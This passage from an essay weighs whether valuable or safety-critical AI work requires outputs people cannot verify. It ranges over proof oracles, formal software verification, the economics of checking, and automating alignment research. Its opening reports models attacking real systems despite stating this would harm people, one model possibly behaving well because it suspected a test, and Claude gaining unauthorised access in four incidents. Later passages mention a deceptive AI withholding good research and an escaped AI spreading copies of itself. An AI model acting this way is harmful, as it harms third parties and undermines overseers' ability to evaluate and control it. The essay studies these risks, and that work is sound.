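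As the researchers added information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, and after about four additions it said so more than half the time. But when they let it continue the task, it went on attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, a small sample that is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

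Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing it, so its record is weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks.

These results count against judging a system by checking its answers. The models' answers about harm were correct, and people could confirm this, but the answers were a poor guide to what the models would do during a long and difficult task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that this matters outside testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks without supervision.

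Conduct this serious seems to be rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, mostly from testing and training. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. The search did not cover the institute's test.

The figure of four in 481 million is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts, about 2%, showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer review, which Claude itself carried out. In the institute's test, where Mythos 5 had internet access and a hard task, it took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use, because most users' tasks are less like a cyberattack than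 the institute's challenge and involve more access to the outside world than most of Anthropic's transcripts.

So an AI can surpass people at valuable work without being able to destroy the world, and it can behave dangerously while doing work that is easy to check. Yudkowsky could accept both findings and still hold that people can't check the outputs they most need. None of these models has performed a pivotal act, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be one, because it wouldn't stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

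## Which kind of output transformative value requires

People call an AI useful by two standards. One is transforming the economy or science on the scale of the industrial revolution. The other is prevention, which means stopping anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. An AI that did half the world's bookkeeping would help transform the economy but would do almost nothing for prevention. A cheap device that let inspectors find secret data centres might help a great deal with prevention without making anyone noticeably richer.

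Mistakes also matter more for avoiding catastrophe than for making a profit. A company that throws away a tenth of its AI's work can still profit from the rest. But if one in ten of the AI systems it releases could cause a catastrophe, the other nine don't make up for it. The two goals might therefore differ in whether they require outputs that people can't check.

### An oracle in a box

Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is about preventing harm from AI. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it would be safer than one that acts in the world. Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm, so she keeps adding restrictions. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. The AI would use those bits to tell people which of two policies would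 better protect the world from AI. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could pick whichever policy leads to a future run by hostile AI.

Alice's last design works like this:

1. People choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.
2. The AI looks for a proof and passes it to a simple checking program.
3. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
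4. Thermite destroys the checker, and people see only the 1 or the 0.

Bob agrees that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless". Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers that researchers at MIRI hardly ever know which theorem they want to prove. He thinks their field would be only a week or a month ahead if they had always had the box, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. Alice could let the AI suggest theorems too, but then it could slip a trap into a design for future AI.

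The box is safe because the AI has little choice over what people learn. A 1 means the theorem is true, as long as the checker has no bugs, and a 0 means only that the AI did not supply a valid proof.

Bob may underestimate how much people could get out of the AI. In a reply to the dialogue, a commenter points out that they could extract a whole solution by asking about one digit at a time. To find a 100-digit binary code that satisfies some formula, they ask whether a solution exists that starts with 1, fix the first digit according to the answer, and go on to the second. After 100 questions they have the code. If the AI proves every true statement they ask about, the code depends only on their questions, so the AI can't influence which code they get. If it sometimes stays silent, it can steer them, but the commenter thinks such an AI could cause trouble anyway.

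So the box could supply designs as well as verdicts, provided that someone can state formally what the design has to do.

### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes 20 uses for a theorem prover, to counter the view that such tools would not help with alignment at all. They include an encryption scheme that quantum computers can't break, programs whose effects stay within fixed limits of space and time, and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". The most ambitious use is solving alignment. The post suggests defining an AI as aligned if simulated copies of everyone alive, given unlimited time to study the world it created, would agree that it is.

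This oracle is much more powerful than Alice's. It translates a problem from ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement, proves the statement and writes a readable summary. Commenters objected that the translation is the hard part, and that a theorem prover normally starts from a statement someone has already formalised. One proposed use is to beat the stock market. A commenter replied that the difficulty would be finding the right theorem to prove, and noted that people had spent years trying to specify formally the much simpler goal of an AI that makes diamonds. The list's author conceded that only two or three of the uses were practical with the AI systems likely to exist before a superintelligence.

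The objection applies to most of the list. Nobody knows how to define "harmless" mathematically, and a proof based on a poor definition could give people false confidence. For example, if "harmless" only meant avoiding certain words, a provably harmless chatbot could still talk someone into a crime. The proposed definition of alignment has a similar weakness, because an AI might create a world that looks good to anyone who studies it but isn't. Encryption is a better candidate, since cryptographers already have formal definitions of security.

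Bob and the commenters largely agree that people would benefit from a proof oracle mainly in fields where they already know how to write down what they want.

### From the Riemann hypothesis to 123 libraries

AI has since proved Alice's example, the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof has not made it any harder to build a dangerous AI. Bob was right about that theorem, but it is a weak test of his general claim because mathematicians cared about it for reasons unrelated to AI. The proof also did not test Alice's box, because Alpöge published all 17 million lines, while mathematicians would have learned from the box only that a proof exists.

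Software is a better test, because programmers often know exactly which theorem they want proved, for example that a program never crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, more than ten times as many as the Riemann proof.

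The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by "fuzzing", in which a small test program feeds a library enormous numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many for fuzzing to cover.

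Proofs like these used to be too expensive for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and that it had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

The guarantee covers only the test programs, running on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. Other software may use the same library in ways the test programs don't, and a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. But within those limits, people no longer have to trust either the library's authors or Claude.

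In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make this kind of work common. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. He called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker, but the false Collatz proof of July 2026 showed that this claim was too strong. His prediction about cost has been much more accurate.

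So a system that only proves theorems chosen by people is quite useful in the ordinary sense. Bob meant that it is useless for saving the world, and the 123 libraries don't refute that. An attacker can look for a flaw in another library, and verified software doesn't stop a company from building a dangerous AI on its own computers.

### Many modest contributions

Bob dismisses work of this kind as adding one more thing to a big pool. Christiano doesn't think that any single act needs to be pivotal, and he expects such contributions to add up. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he lists removing opportunities for a dangerous AI to grow as one such contribution. For example, an escaped AI could use security holes to take over computers and run more copies of itself.

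Ten measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would together remove about 65% of the original risk, but only if they don't all leave the same gap. An intelligent opponent would look for such a gap.

Christiano also thinks a company powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act would be dangerous, because it could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks persuading governments to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but a more realistic hope than a pivotal act.

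If he is right, people can check many of the outputs that prevention requires. They can run a proof through a checker or repeat an experiment that shows a model deceiving its developers. But someone eventually has to decide whether a more capable AI is safe to build, and verifying more libraries will not settle that.

### Doing more of what people already do

Economic transformation may require few outputs beyond people's own abilities. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from it doing ordinary jobs. They disagree with the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to emphasize scientific research.

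Their main evidence is the history of the American economy. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development (R&D) and about as much to public research. Together, these account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

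They also estimate that 1% more labour raises economic output by about 0.6%, around five times as much as 1% more research does. If those figures held for very large changes, ten times as much labour would make the economy about four times as big, while ten times as much research would make it only 1.3 times as big.

Employers can already judge most ordinary work, or they wouldn't pay for it. One accountant can prepare a tax return and another can check it. No country has enough accountants to prepare a billion returns in a day, so an AI that did so would exceed human ability in quantity, even though an accountant could easily prepare any one of the returns. People couldn't check that many returns individually either, so they would have to rely on samples or software.

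Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that an AI could do only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job by reasoning alone. Those six include only one of the job's five most important tasks, among which are handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of a scientist's job.

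One weakness of the historical argument is that it measures what research contributed when societies did a modest amount of it, and AI might increase research far more than other work. If robots are slow to build, for example, AI might multiply research by 1,000 while only doubling ordinary labour. By the same estimates as before, the extra research would make the economy 2.3 times as big, while the extra labour would make it only 1.5 times as big. The accounting also credits equipment with some gains that began with research, such as gains from computers, which had to be invented before companies could buy them. A cure for a common cancer would also be worth far more to patients than it would add to output per hour.

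Some people expect AI to speed up AI research in particular. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, describes the usual story as an "intelligence explosion" followed by an industrial one. Erdil and Barnett doubt this story because AI research needs computer chips for experiments as well as ideas. They point to an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace labour with machinery. If AI researchers could replace chips with ideas no more easily than that, and both were equally important at the start, unlimited thinking with a fixed number of chips would raise the output of AI research only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

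Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. It found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest, according to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Even in research, then, people seem to use AI largely for work they could do themselves.

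The case for breakthroughs rests on fewer but more striking results, such as AlphaFold's protein structures and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI found that proof long before it had taken over most office jobs, which seems to count against the idea that ordinary work comes first. But Erdil and Barnett could accept that the proof came early, because proving theorems is pure reasoning and easy to check, and verifier's law predicts early success on such tasks. They are probably right about where most AI income will come from in the next few years. They are less convincing about the largest long-run gains, because a few discoveries could matter more than any amount of extra bookkeeping.

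### How the cost of checking limits the gain

Whether AI does ordinary work or research, somebody usually has to check the results. Suppose a result costs $100 to produce and $20 to check, for a total of $120. If AI makes production 100 times cheaper, the total falls to $21, so the checked result is only 5.7 times cheaper. Even if production were free, it would be only six times cheaper.

AI also has to get things right. If only some of its attempts succeed, people have to check the failures too. The table generously assumes that people succeed every time.

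| Who does the work | Producing one attempt | Checking one attempt | Attempts that succeed | Cost of one good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 20 | All | 120 |
| AI | 1 | 20 | All | 21 |
| AI | 1 | 20 | One in four | 84 |
| AI | 1 | 20 | One in ten | 210 |
| AI, with checking 100 times cheaper | 1 | 0.2 | All | 1.2 |
| AI, with checking 100 times cheaper | 1 | 0.2 | One in ten | 12 |

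An AI that succeeds one time in ten is worse than no AI when checking each attempt costs 20 units, but it makes good results ten times cheaper when checking costs 0.2. The low cost of checking helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where a computer can reject thousands of bad proofs.

Security researchers have already run into this limit. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. If each one took an hour to confirm or dismiss, a single expert working full time would need more than eleven years to get through the list.

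*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The researchers also reported spending substantial time checking what AI produced, and a shift towards safer questions.

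For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. That is far below 5.7, although the scientists estimated their own savings, which people often do badly. Checking is only one reason the figure is low. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI helps less in the laboratory, where it may take months of work to find out whether a hypothesis is true. Codreanu himself told Gamble in an interview that discovery is still limited by tasks AI may not yet do well.

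Records of how people use AI give a rougher idea of how much they check its output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed scientific expertise. This probably understates how much scientists check, since the records leave out checks made outside the chat, such as looking up a reference in the library.

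Some economists now treat verification as a separate cost. In a model that Catalini and colleagues published in February 2026, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the work stays high because it depends on human time and experience. People can therefore put to good use only as much AI work as they can verify. The model may explain why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose outputs people can judge in seconds.

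Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of checkers to get worse. People become experts partly by doing routine junior work, so companies that automate that work will have fewer experts later. Companies will also be tempted to skip the checks. In the earlier example, skipping saves 20 per result. If one result in a hundred is bad and costs the company 500, it loses an average of 5 per result and still gains 15 by skipping. If each bad result also costs other people 10,000, they lose an average of 100 per result. According to MIT Sloan's account of the model, programmers already face more AI-written code than they can review, and it often ships anyway.

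The model is theoretical, and its gloomier predictions depend on people continuing to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. This is a serious concern when one language model reviews a legal contract written by another, but it hardly applies to a proof checker, which follows fixed rules. In fields where people can state precisely what they want, the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of production, as it did for the 123 libraries.

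*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) predicts that as AI makes it cheaper to buy pieces of work from different suppliers and combine them, companies will do this more, but that the increase will be smaller where the results are expensive to verify. If verification is expensive only because nobody has invested in the tools for it, better tools should remove the obstacle.

An output that nobody can check may still be valuable. A company that happens to follow a brilliant strategy profits even if nobody could have confirmed that it was brilliant. But its directors can't reliably distinguish that strategy from ten plausible bad ones. Economic transformation therefore doesn't require outputs beyond human evaluation, and most of it will probably come from outputs that are easy to evaluate.

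### Research that people can judge only by argument

Prevention is harder, because deciding whether a more capable AI is safe depends on research that people can only partly check. In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts such research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a chosen measure improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
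| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| "Conceptual research" | They think about it and argue | Making an overall case that a new system is safe |

The distinction depends on how people can test an idea, not on how much insight it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. By contrast, people have argued about philosophy, politics and the distant future for centuries without settling many of the main questions.

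He is fairly optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that people can test. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 supports his optimism. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception, without making the models less capable. Their best method worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate test of the model's behaviour over long conversations. These are good results on problems with a score, but they don't show that the agents could judge whether the scores measure the right thing.

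Even in ordinary science, people can be wrong about what an experiment measures. In a discussion of the essay, a commenter described finding two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both. The commenter thought that one of them rested on a conceptual error, a mistaken assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that once a person or an AI suggests this explanation, researchers can probably design an experiment to test it.

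The commenter then raised a harder case, in which an AI says that a paper isn't missing any important ideas. A reader can't verify that, though they can usually tell whether the AI is right when it names a missing idea. Carlsmith answered that companies face the same difficulty when they use AI for other research, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. This is only partly true, because a company that overlooks a better design for its next model loses some money, while one that overlooks a flaw in a safety argument may have no chance to correct the mistake. Another commenter pointed out that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by their revenue, but have no such measure for alignment. Carlsmith agreed it is very possible that AI will be inherently easier to use for improving capabilities than for alignment.

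How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research people need. Carlsmith's immediate goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one mainly through experiments, without major conceptual advances. He assumes that they will need such advances to build a safe superintelligence, but by then they would have the AI to help. He admits that even the first goal requires somebody to combine the experimental results into an overall judgement that the system is safe, which is partly conceptual work.

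Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. People's judgement is systematically flawed on some of the tasks involved, so the research could contain errors that nobody notices and still produce a convincing safety assessment. If the AI is deceptive, people need a much higher standard of evidence. Carlsmith notes that such an AI could also hold back good research, and people would not detect this by checking the research it hands over.

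His main proposal is to use AI to run large numbers of experiments on judgement itself:

- Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the AI's help.
- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which aids help readers find them.
- They could train an AI only on information from before a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

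Such experiments would be much more informative than the few small trials of debate and written critiques so far, but they would still measure judgement only on questions where somebody knows the answer. Results on those questions can carry over badly to others. For example, Wen and colleagues' flaw detector worked almost perfectly on deliberately planted flaws but no better than chance on other flaws.

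If people can't judge the case for a more capable system, they can decline to build it. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if automated research goes well, because the research will take time. But governments would have to decide how long to wait, what to do if a rival country keeps building, and what evidence would be enough to resume. They can't settle these questions in advance by proof or experiment, so they will have to judge any plan, including one written by an AI, by the arguments for it.
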